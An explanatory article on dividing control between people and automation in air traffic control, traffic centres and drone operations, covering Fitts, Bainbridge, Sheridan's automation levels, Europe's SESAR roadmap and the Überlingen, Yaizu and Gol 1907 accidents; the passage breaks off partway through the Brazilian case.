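# People and automation in air traffic control, traffic centres and drone operations: who controls, who supervises and who answers for errors

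## How control is divided between people and machines

People and machines share the work of controlling air traffic, running railways and motorways, and flying drones. In each job, a person at a desk is in charge of vehicles they are not aboard, while software does a growing share of the monitoring and calculating and, in places, carries out some of the actions. Psychologists and engineers have worked on how to divide these tasks since the mid-twentieth century, and accident investigators have repeatedly had to explain how a particular division failed.

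Air traffic controllers are licensed to give aircraft instructions and keep them apart. Controllers in a tower handle the runways and the aircraft close by. Each controller in a radar centre takes a block of airspace, called a sector, and follows the aircraft crossing it on a display. Controllers still work mainly by voice, telling a pilot over the radio to turn, climb, descend or slow down, and the pilot reads the instruction back. They must maintain a minimum distance between aircraft, called separation, which in radar-controlled cruising airspace is typically five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

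Operators in traffic centres control vehicles indirectly. On a motorway they watch cameras and road detectors, lower the speed limits on overhead signs, close lanes and send out patrols, but they cannot steer a particular car. A railway signaller sets a train's route, and equipment called an interlocking stops the signaller from setting any route that conflicts with one already set.

A remote pilot flies or supervises a drone from a control station over a radio link. Some pilots steer the drone continuously, but many enter a route and watch the drone fly it. If the radio connection drops (a lost link), the drone does what its makers or crew programmed beforehand, such as circling or flying home, and the pilot cannot control it until the link returns.

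### The layers that keep aircraft apart

Planning begins hours before a flight. Airlines file their routes, and flow managers keep some aircraft on the ground when too many would reach one sector at once. Once aircraft are airborne, the controller looks for pairs that will come too close and gives one of the pilots an instruction, ideally several minutes in advance.

If that fails, there are still safety nets, which are automatic systems that warn of danger normal control has failed to prevent. On the ground, a conflict alert flashes or sounds at the controller's desk when two aircraft are too close or soon will be. In the cockpit, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works without help from the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, radio devices that reply with an identity and a height. TCAS first points out the other aircraft. Then, some 15 to 35 seconds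 before the two would be closest, it can issue a resolution advisory, an order to the pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Finally, pilots can look out for other aircraft themselves, but this is little use in cloud or at the closing speed of two jets, and a drone has no pilot on board to do it.

One safety net, the conflict alert, warns the controller of a problem, but the controller still has to work out a solution and radio it to the pilots. The other, the resolution advisory, gives the pilots a solution directly, and in many centres the controller learns of it only when a pilot reports it.

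### What Fitts proposed in 1951

The first thorough study of how to divide air traffic control work between people and machines came from ten American psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. They spent the summer of 1950 visiting control centres and questioning staff, as part of a research programme funded by the Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body planning the next generation of equipment. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), described four possible futures. In the first, machines would do everything. In the second, machines would do everything while a person monitored them. In the third, people would keep certain critical functions while machines did most of the work. In the fourth, people would stay in charge, with far better displays and computers to help them.

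To choose among these, the group compared the abilities of people and machines. They thought people were better at detecting faint signals (the eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night), recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience from years of memory, and reasoning from particular cases to a general rule. They thought machines were faster and stronger, did not tire of routine, calculated better, could store a fact briefly and then erase it completely, and could do several things at once. Pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start correcting the aircraft from their instruments after experimenters had blindfolded and disoriented them; an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. Later writers named this comparison the Fitts list.

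Fitts and his group admitted that some of their statements about human and machine strengths were little better than informed opinion, and that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. Their caution was wise, since machines now do well at recognising patterns and at inductive reasoning, both of which the group had listed as human strengths.

The warning Fitts and colleagues gave about monitoring has held up better. They thought that having a person watch while a machine works was one of the worst arrangements for anyone who has to stay alert, even though it seems a natural compromise. People get bored when little happens, and a bored monitor stops following the traffic. If an emergency then occurs, the monitor can't make sensible decisions without knowing what happened in the minutes before it. The group therefore proposed that machines should monitor people. Equipment that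 checks controllers' decisions might, for instance, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked roughly like this, with people moving the trains and largely automatic machinery guarding against collisions. Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, noted in his foreword that not everyone would accept such a low opinion of human monitors, and that experiments could settle the matter.

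### Bainbridge and the leftover tasks

People kept ending up as monitors anyway. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers who think operators are unreliable, she argued, automate whatever they can. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody chose to suit human strengths, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

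Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. After a long period of only monitoring, the same operator may overshoot and have to correct, without knowing whether the problem is a fault in the plant or his own control. Knowledge fades in a similar way. Operators also need time to understand what the process is currently doing. In manual plants, they would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator called in by an alarm does not have that time. Because the alarm means that something is wrong, the operator also needs more skill than usual, despite having lost some through lack of practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, whom the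 next generation could not replace.

Monitoring is no easier than taking over. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The plant therefore needs alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. If the owners installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as they are made and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Her last irony is that the systems that least often need human help may need the most spending on training.

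Most of this is reasoning from a handful of plant studies, and none of it is based on measurements of controllers. Some of it applies better to some kinds of transport than to others. Her simplest remedy, an automatic shutdown, has a fair equivalent on a railway, where signals can go to red and trains stop, but, as she saw, it has none for aircraft in flight. For roads, the worry about idle operators has at least reached official guidance. *Automation and Human Factors*, from the World Road Association (PIARC), warns designers against automating so much that the user is bored or has too little to do.

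Bainbridge also agreed with earlier critics that a list of what people and machines each do best was no longer enough, because it leaves out how the two will work together and how the person will stay skilled and motivated. That criticism of the list is fair, but it is less fair to the 1951 report as a whole, which recommended active and interesting human jobs in the same chapter as the list.

### Four functions, each with its own degree

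Automation rarely takes over a whole task. *Flight to the Future* (National Research Council, 1997), a study of human factors in American air traffic control, counts a device as automation if it takes over all or part of a function that a person used to perform. It uses a ten-step scale of automation from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

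Suppose two airliners are cruising at 36,000 feet on converging tracks. In six minutes they will pass two nautical miles apart, but the rule requires at least five.

When little of the *gathering* is automated, the controller asks both pilots for their positions by radio and writes them down. With more automation, radar and transponders put both aircraft on the display with their height and speed. At the high end, software also dims or removes traffic it classes as irrelevant, and the controller works from what is left.

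For *analysis*, a controller without help mentally projects the tracks of both aircraft forward. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists this task, extrapolating complex paths through space and time, among controllers' weak points. A more automated system calculates the closest approach and shows the pair with the time remaining. A highly automated system also ranks the pair against every other conflict in the sector and attaches a confidence estimate, so the controller only has to read the result.

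*Deciding* is where Sheridan's ten steps fit best. Applied to the two airliners, they come out like this:

| Level | What the computer does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Finds a solution and issues it |
| 2 | Lists all the workable turns, climbs, descents and speed changes | Picks one |
| 3 | Narrows the list to two or three | Picks one |
| 4 | Suggests one: send the westbound aircraft down to 35,000 feet | Uses it or finds another |
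| 5 | Sends that instruction if the controller approves | Approves or declines |
| 6 | Sends it after, say, 20 seconds | Can veto it within the 20 seconds |
| 7 | Sends it, then reports it | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Sends it and reports it only on request | Has to think of asking |
| 9 | Sends it and reports it only if its program calls for that | May never know |
| 10 | Sends it and reports nothing | Has no part in it |

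*Acting*, finally, is least automated when the controller speaks the instruction and the pilot flies it. With more automation, the controller clicks once to send the instruction as text to the cockpit by data link, a digital message channel. With the most automation, the instruction loads automatically into the aircraft's flight computer and the aircraft turns while the controller and pilots watch.

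How much a system automates each stage of a task matters more than any single overall number. A conflict alert automates the gathering of information and much of the analysis but leaves the decision to the controller. TCAS also automates the decision but, in most aircraft, leaves the flying to the pilots. A set of NASA slides draws the same contrast with displays of nearby aircraft. A screen may show all of them or only the most likely threat, or the system may simply call out "climb".

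In 1998 the National Research Council recommended that the level of automation depend on a task's risk. A computer may pass an aircraft to the next controller on its own, because the result is predictable. Instructing a pilot is riskier, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction wrongly. For tasks like that the council recommended automation no higher than level 4, and it preferred that controllers carry out the computer's suggestion by hand or voice, since doing so encourages them to review it first.

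Researchers disagree about whether such models predict anything. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies in complex process control, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that models from human factors research had been of little use in forecasting how people and automation would perform. This is a serious objection to choosing a level from the scale and expecting that choice to make a system safe. It is a weaker objection to using the four functions to describe what a system does and what it leaves to the person, which is hard to do without them.

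### Supervising, and how it goes wrong

In *supervisory control*, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and steps in when needed. For example, a remote pilot enters the route for a survey flight and then follows the drone on a map.

People who do this work are sometimes *in the loop* and sometimes *on the loop*. A controller is in the loop at level 5, where the computer sends an instruction only if the controller approves it. A motorway operator is on the loop when the signs lower the speed limit automatically as a queue forms, and the change stands unless the operator cancels it. According to an article on SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, the loop should not be treated as a yes-or-no choice, because the real choice is among levels. The table supports this, although the step from level 5 to level 6 is a large one.

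*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. For example, a controller who has found no errors in a computer-generated list of conflicts for a year may stop checking aircraft pairs that are not on it. This is complacent if the list misses one conflicting pair in a thousand. Rarely checking a near-perfect system may be sensible, so experimenters who study complacency have to establish how reliable the system was.

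*Automation bias* is acting on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, despite other evidence to the contrary. For example, a train driver tells a signaller that a tree is lying across the track, but the signaller lets the next train through because the screen shows no warning.

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the loss of awareness and skill that makes a passive supervisor slow to take over. If software guiding fifteen aircraft fails, the controller must find out which of them are climbing, and to what height, before giving any instructions. The controller does not have the time that Bainbridge's process operators had, who arrived up to half an hour early to learn what the plant was doing before they took over.

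### Authority, means and answerability

Everyday talk about "control" combines three things that tend to be separate in accidents. *Authority* is the right, under the rules, to decide. The *means to act* are the information, working controls, skill and time needed to put a decision into effect. Being *answerable* means having to explain the outcome afterwards, and perhaps losing a licence or facing a court over it.

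One person can hold two of these without the third. A remote pilot who loses the link to a drone still has the authority to redirect it and will have to account for where it comes down, but cannot steer it. The captain of an Airbus A320 has authority over the aircraft, but the National Research Council noted in 1997 that the crew can override the software that keeps it within its flight limits only by switching off certain flight control computers. Crews of the MD-11 and the Boeing 777 can exceed the equivalent limits.

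Time is the means of control that designers most easily overlook. A controller who has 20 seconds to veto an instruction but needs 40 to understand it has no effective veto. In its 1998 recommendations, the National Research Council tied the safety consequences of an automation failure to the margin by which the time available exceeds the time people need to recover. The council also worried that controllers, pilots and airline operations centres could lose track of who held authority if pilots were given more freedom to choose their own paths.

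Bainbridge described the monitor's job as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. She saw this combination as the hardest on the operator. The operator remains answerable for the work while steadily losing the ability to do it. A machine, by contrast, may be fully able to send an instruction, but no court can punish it, so somebody else has to answer for what it sends.

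### Europe's automation levels

Europe has an official plan for moving controllers up a scale of this kind. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's partnership for modernising air traffic management, wants automation because traffic is expected to grow. Its *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) reports nearly 11 million flights in 2019 and forecasts about 16 million a year by 2050, with drones and high-altitude aircraft also using the airspace.

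The plan's appendix, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, gives the human a title at each level from 1 to 4. At level 1 the controller is an "enhanced decision-maker". For the two converging airliners, the software would show all the feasible solutions and the controller would choose one. At level 2 the controller is a "director". The software works out the best solution, and the controller evaluates it, improves it if necessary and makes the final decision. At level 3 the controller is a "supervisor" who decides which aircraft the automation will guide and can override it, for instance because of something the software has no data about. At level 4 the system runs by itself and the controller is a "safeguarder". If the system detects that it may be about to leave the conditions its designers built it for, it suggests dropping back to level 3 or lower.

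The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects European air traffic management to be at automation level 0 in 2030, with machine learning being introduced gradually. It expects level 2 in 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, level 4 by 2045. It says simple tasks can reach high levels without artificial intelligence, while complex ones will probably need it.

Levels 1 and 2 stay within what the American council thought prudent in 1998 for risky tasks. Levels 3 and 4 go beyond it. Level 4 comes close to the job that Bainbridge described, because the controller mainly watches and then has to take over when the situation has become too complex for the software. The roadmap includes training schemes meant to help controllers retain their skills and measurements meant to show early that the system is deteriorating. It also assumes that the software will detect in time when it is reaching its limits. The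 roadmap is less clear about who answers for errors. It says that people and automation are to "share responsibility" for safety, but does not specify what the automation's share would amount to after an accident.

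## Überlingen, 2002: the controller and the cockpit system gave opposite orders

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 freighter near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Swiss centre in Zurich was controlling both aircraft. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller began telling the Tupolev's pilots to descend. As he finished, TCAS, the cockpit collision-avoidance system, ordered them to climb and the Boeing's pilots to descend, but both aircraft descended.

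The BFU, Germany's federal bureau for investigating air accidents, concluded in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not issued its resolution advisories. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, showed that the two advisories would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them.

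### How TCAS works

TCAS queries nearby transponders about once a second. It uses the time the reply takes to calculate an aircraft's distance, and a directional antenna to find its direction. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

From successive replies TCAS calculates how fast the other aircraft is closing in, and from that the time left. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2011 guide to the system, which SKYbrary hosts, gives the basic formula:

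time to closest approach (seconds) = distance (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots) × 3,600

When the resolution advisories came at Überlingen, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots. They collided 36 seconds later, the time it takes to cover that distance at that speed.

TCAS also calculates the time until the two aircraft reach the same height, and it normally issues an alert only when both times fall below a threshold. If the aircraft are closing slowly or are already at nearly the same height, it uses fixed distances instead, because they could come dangerously close without the calculated time ever getting short.

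The first alert is a traffic advisory, a spoken "traffic, traffic". At cruising height it comes about 48 seconds before the closest approach. The pilots should then look for the other aircraft and be ready to act, but they should not manoeuvre on this alert alone. The resolution advisory follows at about 35 seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link to give orders in opposite directions. They avoid making the flight paths cross if possible. At Überlingen the Boeing was some 50 feet lower, so it got the order to descend.

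TCAS is designed for pilots to react within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, a fairly gentle manoeuvre. If that is not enough, it orders 2,500 feet per minute, with an expected reaction time of 2.5 seconds.

TCAS issues no resolution advisories when an aircraft is less than about 1,000 feet above the ground. An order to descend there could put the aircraft into the ground, and aircraft around an airport fly close enough together to set off many nuisance alerts. The airliner in the 2025 Washington collision therefore got a traffic advisory but no order to climb.

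### The Zurich centre that night

Two controllers had the night shift. At about 21:15 UTC (23:15 local time), one went to rest in a lounge out of earshot. The other was then responsible for the centre's entire airspace, with an assistant who had no licence to control traffic. Controllers in Zurich had taken such breaks on quiet nights for years, and their managers knew about and tolerated the practice. A Swiss court later convicted four of the company's employees over the accident.

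Technicians were rearranging the sectors in the computer system that night and had switched the radar to a fallback mode to do so. This removed the visual conflict alert from the controller's screen, and nothing on the screen indicated that it was gone. The controller had not read the written instructions for the work, but the BFU found that the instructions didn't mention the loss of the alert. Most of the Zurich controllers it interviewed did not fully know which functions were unavailable in fallback mode. At 21:23 the technicians also switched off the main telephone lines, and the backup telephone system turned out to be faulty. A system manager and a technical expert were in the room and might have helped, but nobody had told the controller why they were there.

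Then the controller had to guide a delayed Airbus A320 into Friedrichshafen, a small airport nearby. For this he needed a second workstation, with its own radio frequency and a radar picture on a different scale, and he rolled his chair back and forth between the two. He tried seven times to telephone Friedrichshafen.

The controller was missing a conflict that one routine instruction would have resolved. At 21:26 he had let the Boeing climb to 36,000 feet, where the Tupolev was already cruising. When the Tupolev's crew first called him at 21:30, the aircraft were 64 nautical miles apart on tracks that crossed at right angles. He had to give the instruction by 21:33:49 to preserve the required separation.

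Controllers at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe got a conflict alert at 21:33:24 and started phoning Zurich twelve seconds later. They tried eleven times and heard an engaged tone, then ringing. Even if the first call had gone through, the Zurich controller would have had only 13 seconds to preserve full separation, though longer to prevent a collision. The rules required Karlsruhe's controllers to get Zurich's agreement before addressing the aircraft directly. The BFU did not fault them for staying off the emergency frequency, where a third voice would probably have added to the confusion.

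Zurich's own visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The BFU listed the understaffing as a cause but not the missing alert, because controllers have to be able to keep aircraft apart without the alert. Treating a safety net this way is reasonable, but it assumes that the controller knows when it is unavailable.

### The last fifty seconds

| Time (UTC) | Zurich controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
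|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | Traffic advisory. The crew have been watching the Boeing on their display for over a minute | Traffic advisory. The copilot has just left his seat for the lavatory |
| 21:34:49 | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | The captain tells the pilot flying to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the message | Starts down just as TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain starts down within seconds |
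| 21:35:03 | Repeats the order | Acknowledges it and keeps descending | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS orders a faster descent, and the captain complies |
| 21:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's call because the A320 is calling too | | Reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collides with the Boeing at 34,890 feet | Collides with the Tupolev |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the resolution advisory and discussed it. Their copilot, who had no duties on this flight and was sitting behind the other pilots, pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The captain, an instructor, answered, "He is guiding us down." Nobody had acknowledged the controller's first order to descend, so he repeated it, and this ended the discussion. He added that there was traffic to their right at 36,000 feet, but the Boeing was on their left and already descending.

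The controller had no good way of knowing that the Boeing was descending. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not clearly show the descent until 21:35:24. By then he had seen the Tupolev going down, thought the problem was solved and turned back to the A320. His plan would have kept the two aircraft apart if the Boeing had stayed level, since the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below the Boeing's cruising height when they collided.

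The Tupolev's captain could have found written support for either order. His airline's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a resolution advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets the world's aviation rules, left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which could be read to mean that the controller's orders took priority. None of the Tupolev's crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator. The BFU thought the crew would have followed the advisory if the controller's order had not come first. The timing supports this, since they were already pushing the nose down when TCAS ordered the climb.

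### The same conflict over Japan, seventeen months earlier

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing near the city of Yaizu towards the path of the same airline's DC-10, which was cruising at 37,000 feet. According to Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller had cleared the climb. The controller noticed the conflict when the aircraft were some ten miles apart and told the 747 to descend. Eurocontrol's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022) recounts that at the same moment TCAS ordered the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain, who could see the DC-10's vapour trail and believed that the controller had taken the whole situation into account, followed the controller's instruction, and both aircraft descended.

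The 747 passed about 130 feet below the DC-10. Both crews had swerved at the last moment, and the 747's swerve was violent enough to injure 100 people on board and throw a drinks trolley through the cabin ceiling. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people. The investigators calculated that if the 747 had followed its advisory, it would have been at 37,800 feet when the aircraft passed each other.

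The conflicting orders in the JAL near collision had been reported before Überlingen. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) described them in June of that year, and FlightGlobal (2001) reported them to the aviation industry. But the full Japanese inquiry took a year and five months. Fullbrook (2002) reported only after the collision in Germany that the investigators were asking for international rules giving the cockpit system priority over the controller.

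In 1998, well before either accident, the Joint Aviation Authorities, a group of European regulators, had advised pilots who receive conflicting orders to follow the resolution advisory. But the Tupolev was Russian and the Boeing was registered in Bahrain, and neither country was a member. Only ICAO could have given every crew the same instruction, and its own documents were inconsistent. Engineers had also developed a software change that would have helped at Überlingen, but it was not yet in service.

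### The rule, and whether pilots follow it

ICAO then changed its rules. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if a controller gives a conflicting instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre against the advisory.

Many pilots still do not follow resolution advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* used radar data covering nine million flight hours and classed only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international federations of controllers and pilots, puts the opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%. Responses had improved by 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third of them incorrectly. Compliance was lower for plain orders to climb or descend, the kind the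 crews received at Überlingen. FlightGlobal reports that it never exceeded 30% for these orders, however long the advisory lasted. About half the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, and up to 22% went the wrong way.

These figures are alarming, but they don't show how much danger resulted. Eurocontrol conceded that its study was not well placed to judge that, and it did not look into pilots' reasons. The figures also depend heavily on what counts as compliance. In the simulator trials in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration on average, but from start to finish in only 68% of the runs.

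Pilots report following advisories more often than radar data show. Eurocontrol's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported not following 15% of advisories and flying against 6%. Some of the gap may come from pilots who responded too weakly and thought they had complied. The pilots' main reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. The 747's captain could also see the DC-10, but the Japanese investigators found it practically impossible to judge another aircraft's movement by eye at such speeds and heights until it is very close.

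Some crews never get an order from TCAS because it is out of service or set to give traffic advisories only. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found aircraft in both conditions flying in European airspace every day. Those set to traffic advisories only averaged 50 a day, according to SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

### Changes to the equipment

The TCAS units at Überlingen could already reverse an advisory, so that the crew first told to descend would be told to climb, and the other crew to descend. They did so only if the aircraft that would now climb was already at least 100 feet above the other. The Tupolev and the Boeing stayed less than 100 feet apart in height as they descended, so this condition was never met. The older version in use over Yaizu could not reverse its advisories in such a situation.

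TCAS version 7.1, whose standard dates from 2008, reverses its orders more readily when two aircraft on a collision course are both climbing or both descending. Eurocontrol's simulation suggested that this change would have saved both aircraft at Überlingen if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new order to climb. The change therefore helps only if at least one crew obeys. A reversal also has little time to work, and pilots who ignored their first order may start to follow it just as the reversal comes. The Tupolev's pilot began pulling back on the control column five seconds before the collision.

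Version 7.1 also replaced a badly worded order, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", with "level off". The old order meant that the pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but Learmount describes an Airbus A319 whose pilot responded to it by climbing much faster.

The controller at Überlingen did not know that TCAS had issued any orders. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because the frequency was busy, and he missed the call. In 2004 the BFU proposed another fix, asking ICAO to have advisories sent to controllers automatically. This would probably have helped less than it seems. If the advisories had appeared with the next radar refresh, at 21:35:00, the controller would have had three seconds to notice and understand them before he repeated his order. They would also have shown him only what TCAS had ordered, and so many pilots fly the wrong way that a controller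 who relied on the display could be badly misled about where the aircraft were going.

The most direct way to improve compliance is to have the autopilot fly the advisory. 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that Airbus built this into the A380 and A350 partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or wrongly. Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. In Pritchett and Fleming's trials, automatic flying made full compliance more common, but compliance fell sharply in "crossing climbs", where the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Training improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

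ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, chooses its advisories differently. Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand and tuned them on millions of simulated encounters. For ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a statistical model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and put a cost on each outcome. A collision costs an enormous amount, while an alert or a reversal costs a little. A computer then works backwards from the closest approach. For every combination of positions and speeds, it looks for the advisory with the lowest expected cost:

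expected cost = cost of giving this advisory now + average cost of everything that may follow

The answers go into a large table. In flight, the equipment estimates the situation every second and looks up what to do. Because the model includes uncertainty about pilots' responses, the table allows for slow or missing reactions, which the TCAS rules handled less systematically. ACAS X can also use the satellite positions that aircraft broadcast. A version for large drones can order turns as well as climbs and descents, and carry them out without a pilot.

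Little changes for airline crews, because they get much the same spoken orders and the same rule applies. A better table also doesn't make a crew obey it. The table is harder to check by reading than a set of rules, so much depends on the model and the penalties that the designers chose.

### Should TCAS have the last word?

Even if TCAS judges conflicts no better than a controller, there is a case for giving it priority, because the two crews need opposite orders and at Überlingen only TCAS had given orders to both. If the rule had been that controllers override TCAS, the Tupolev's crew would have been right to descend, but the Boeing's crew had received no instruction from the controller about the conflict. They would have had to catch a message meant for another aircraft, realise that it concerned the one on their display, and ignore their TCAS advisory, all within seconds and with one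 of the two pilots out of his seat. TCAS also had more recent information than the controller, whose radar picture could be 12 seconds old.

Still, TCAS can be wrong. The safety studies in the FAA's guide on SKYbrary estimated that TCAS would cut near collisions by more than 90%, but would also cause a few. If the other aircraft's transponder reports a false height, an advisory can send the pilots towards it. The controller is unlikely to do better, because the height on a controller's screen normally comes from the same transponder. An aircraft with no working transponder is a stronger objection to the rule. A controller may know about it from ordinary radar or from its pilot, while TCAS can't detect it and may order a climb straight into its path. Pilots who follow the rule then lose the benefit of the controller's knowledge, unless they know enough to invoke the exception for safety. That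 exception works better for stalls and high ground, because other cockpit warnings alert pilots to them.

The most troubling case is when one crew obeys its advisory and the other does not. When the Boeing's captain followed the order to descend faster, the height between the two aircraft shrank. Over Yaizu, the DC-10's pilots and the 747's crew avoided a collision by disobeying their advisories, the former pulling up and the latter pushing down. But they could see only in the last few seconds that this was necessary. A pilot who disobeys 30 seconds before a possible collision, because the other crew might be disobeying too, creates the danger he is trying to avoid. The rule that pilots must follow the advisory is therefore right, though it would be much safer if more of them did.

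Under the ICAO procedures already in force in 2002, a controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft once it leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory. Under American guidance from 2001, a crew that doesn't respond to an advisory is in effect taking responsibility for the outcome. Neither text makes the equipment answerable if the crew obey an advisory that is wrong. ICAO's rules of the air still leave the captain responsible for taking whatever action best avoids a collision.

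## Handovers that went wrong: Brazil and Arizona in 2006, Wales in 2018

During an emergency, the Überlingen controller did not know what TCAS had ordered. Handovers can leave people just as ill-informed on an ordinary day, because whoever takes control starts with only the information handed over. In 2006 Brazilian controllers passed a wrong altitude from one to the next until two aircraft collided over the Amazon. The same year, an American drone pilot switched consoles and stopped the drone's engine without realising it. In 2018 a British crew cut the engine of an army drone that was flying itself safely away from a bad landing.

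All three cases involved *mode confusion*. A mode is a setting that changes what a machine does, or what one of its controls or displayed numbers means. Someone who is mistaken about the mode can read the display correctly, or move a lever as intended, and still get a result they did not expect.

### Brazil: a planned level in the place of a cleared one

On 29 September 2006 an Embraer Legacy business jet was flying north from São José dos Campos to Manaus on its delivery flight to the American company ExcelAire. Gol flight 1907, a Boeing 737 with 154 people on board, was coming the other way on the same airway. They met head on at 37,000 feet at 19:56 UTC, and their left wings struck. The 737 lost about a third of its left wing, went into a spiral dive and broke up, according to the *Final Report* (2008) by CENIPA, the Brazilian air force's accident investigation centre. Everyone on board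 died. The Legacy lost part of a winglet but stayed controllable, and its crew landed at a military airfield with all seven occupants unhurt.

The Legacy's flight plan had it at 37,000 feet as far as Brasília, 36,000 feet on the next stretch and 38,000 feet for the last part. But a flight plan is only a request. Pilots in controlled airspace stay at their assigned level until a controller changes it, and no controller told the Legacy's crew to descend at Brasília.

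On the radar display in Brasília, each aircraft had a label with two numbers in hundreds of feet. The left number was the aircraft's reported height, and the right number was the cleared level, the height a controller had authorised. An equals sign between them meant that the reported height came from the aircraft's transponder, so "370=370" meant that an aircraft was flying at 37,000 feet as instructed.

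The software could change the right-hand number automatically. Two minutes before an aircraft reached a point where its flight plan had a new level, the software replaced the cleared level with the planned one to prompt the controller to consider the change. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account, the Legacy's label changed from "370=370" to "370=360" as it neared Brasília. The electronic flight strip, a line of flight details that controllers also work from, had the same flaw. For the stretch after Brasília, the software had copied the planned 360 into the box for the cleared level before anyone had cleared the aircraft to fly at it. The controllers' manual defined that box in two different ways, and neither definition included a warning that the number might be unauthorised.

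So "360" could mean either that the Legacy had permission to descend or that somebody still had to decide whether it should. The correct meaning depended on what an earlier controller had said over the radio.

### How the wrong level travelled

Brasília and the planned descent were both inside sector 5, but the sector 5 controller handed the Legacy to sector 7 unusually early, before it reached Brasília. He had not cleared the descent and did not tell sector 7 so. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the investigation because the Legacy was registered in the United States and the 737 was built there. In its *U.S. Detailed Comments on Draft Final Report of Aircraft Accident*, the NTSB said that the sector 7 controller had probably seen 360 and assumed a colleague had already given the instruction. The NTSB placed the main duty to clear the descent, or to warn the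 next controller, on sector 5.

For several minutes the label still showed evidence against this assumption, because the transponder was reporting flight level 370. The transponder stopped replying at 19:02, about seven minutes after the Legacy passed Brasília.

Investigators tested the equipment and found no fault. The transponder had gone into standby, probably because one of the pilots had switched it there by accident, but nobody could establish how. American observers sitting in a Legacy cockpit noticed that a pilot could comfortably rest his feet on top of the footrest guards instead of in the footrests. In that position, the captain's right foot could touch the panel that controls the transponder. The NTSB considered this one of several possible explanations.

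The transponder's standby mode also disabled the Legacy's collision avoidance system (TCAS) and prevented the Gol aircraft's TCAS from detecting the Legacy. The Legacy's pilots did not notice that they had lost this protection. Afterwards the NTSB, working with CENIPA, asked the US Federal Aviation Administration to require a warning light and sound that pilots must acknowledge whenever a collision avoidance system stops working in flight.

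When the transponder's height disappeared from the controller's display, the software substituted an estimate from a military height-finding radar. The main sign of the change was that an equals sign became a "Z". Brazil used these estimates for air defence, and controllers were not supposed to separate aircraft with them. The first estimates happened to make it look as if the Legacy was descending to 36,000 feet, and they became erratic later, as it flew away from the radar. This was worse than a blank, because the unreliable estimates seemed to confirm a belief that the accurate height had contradicted.

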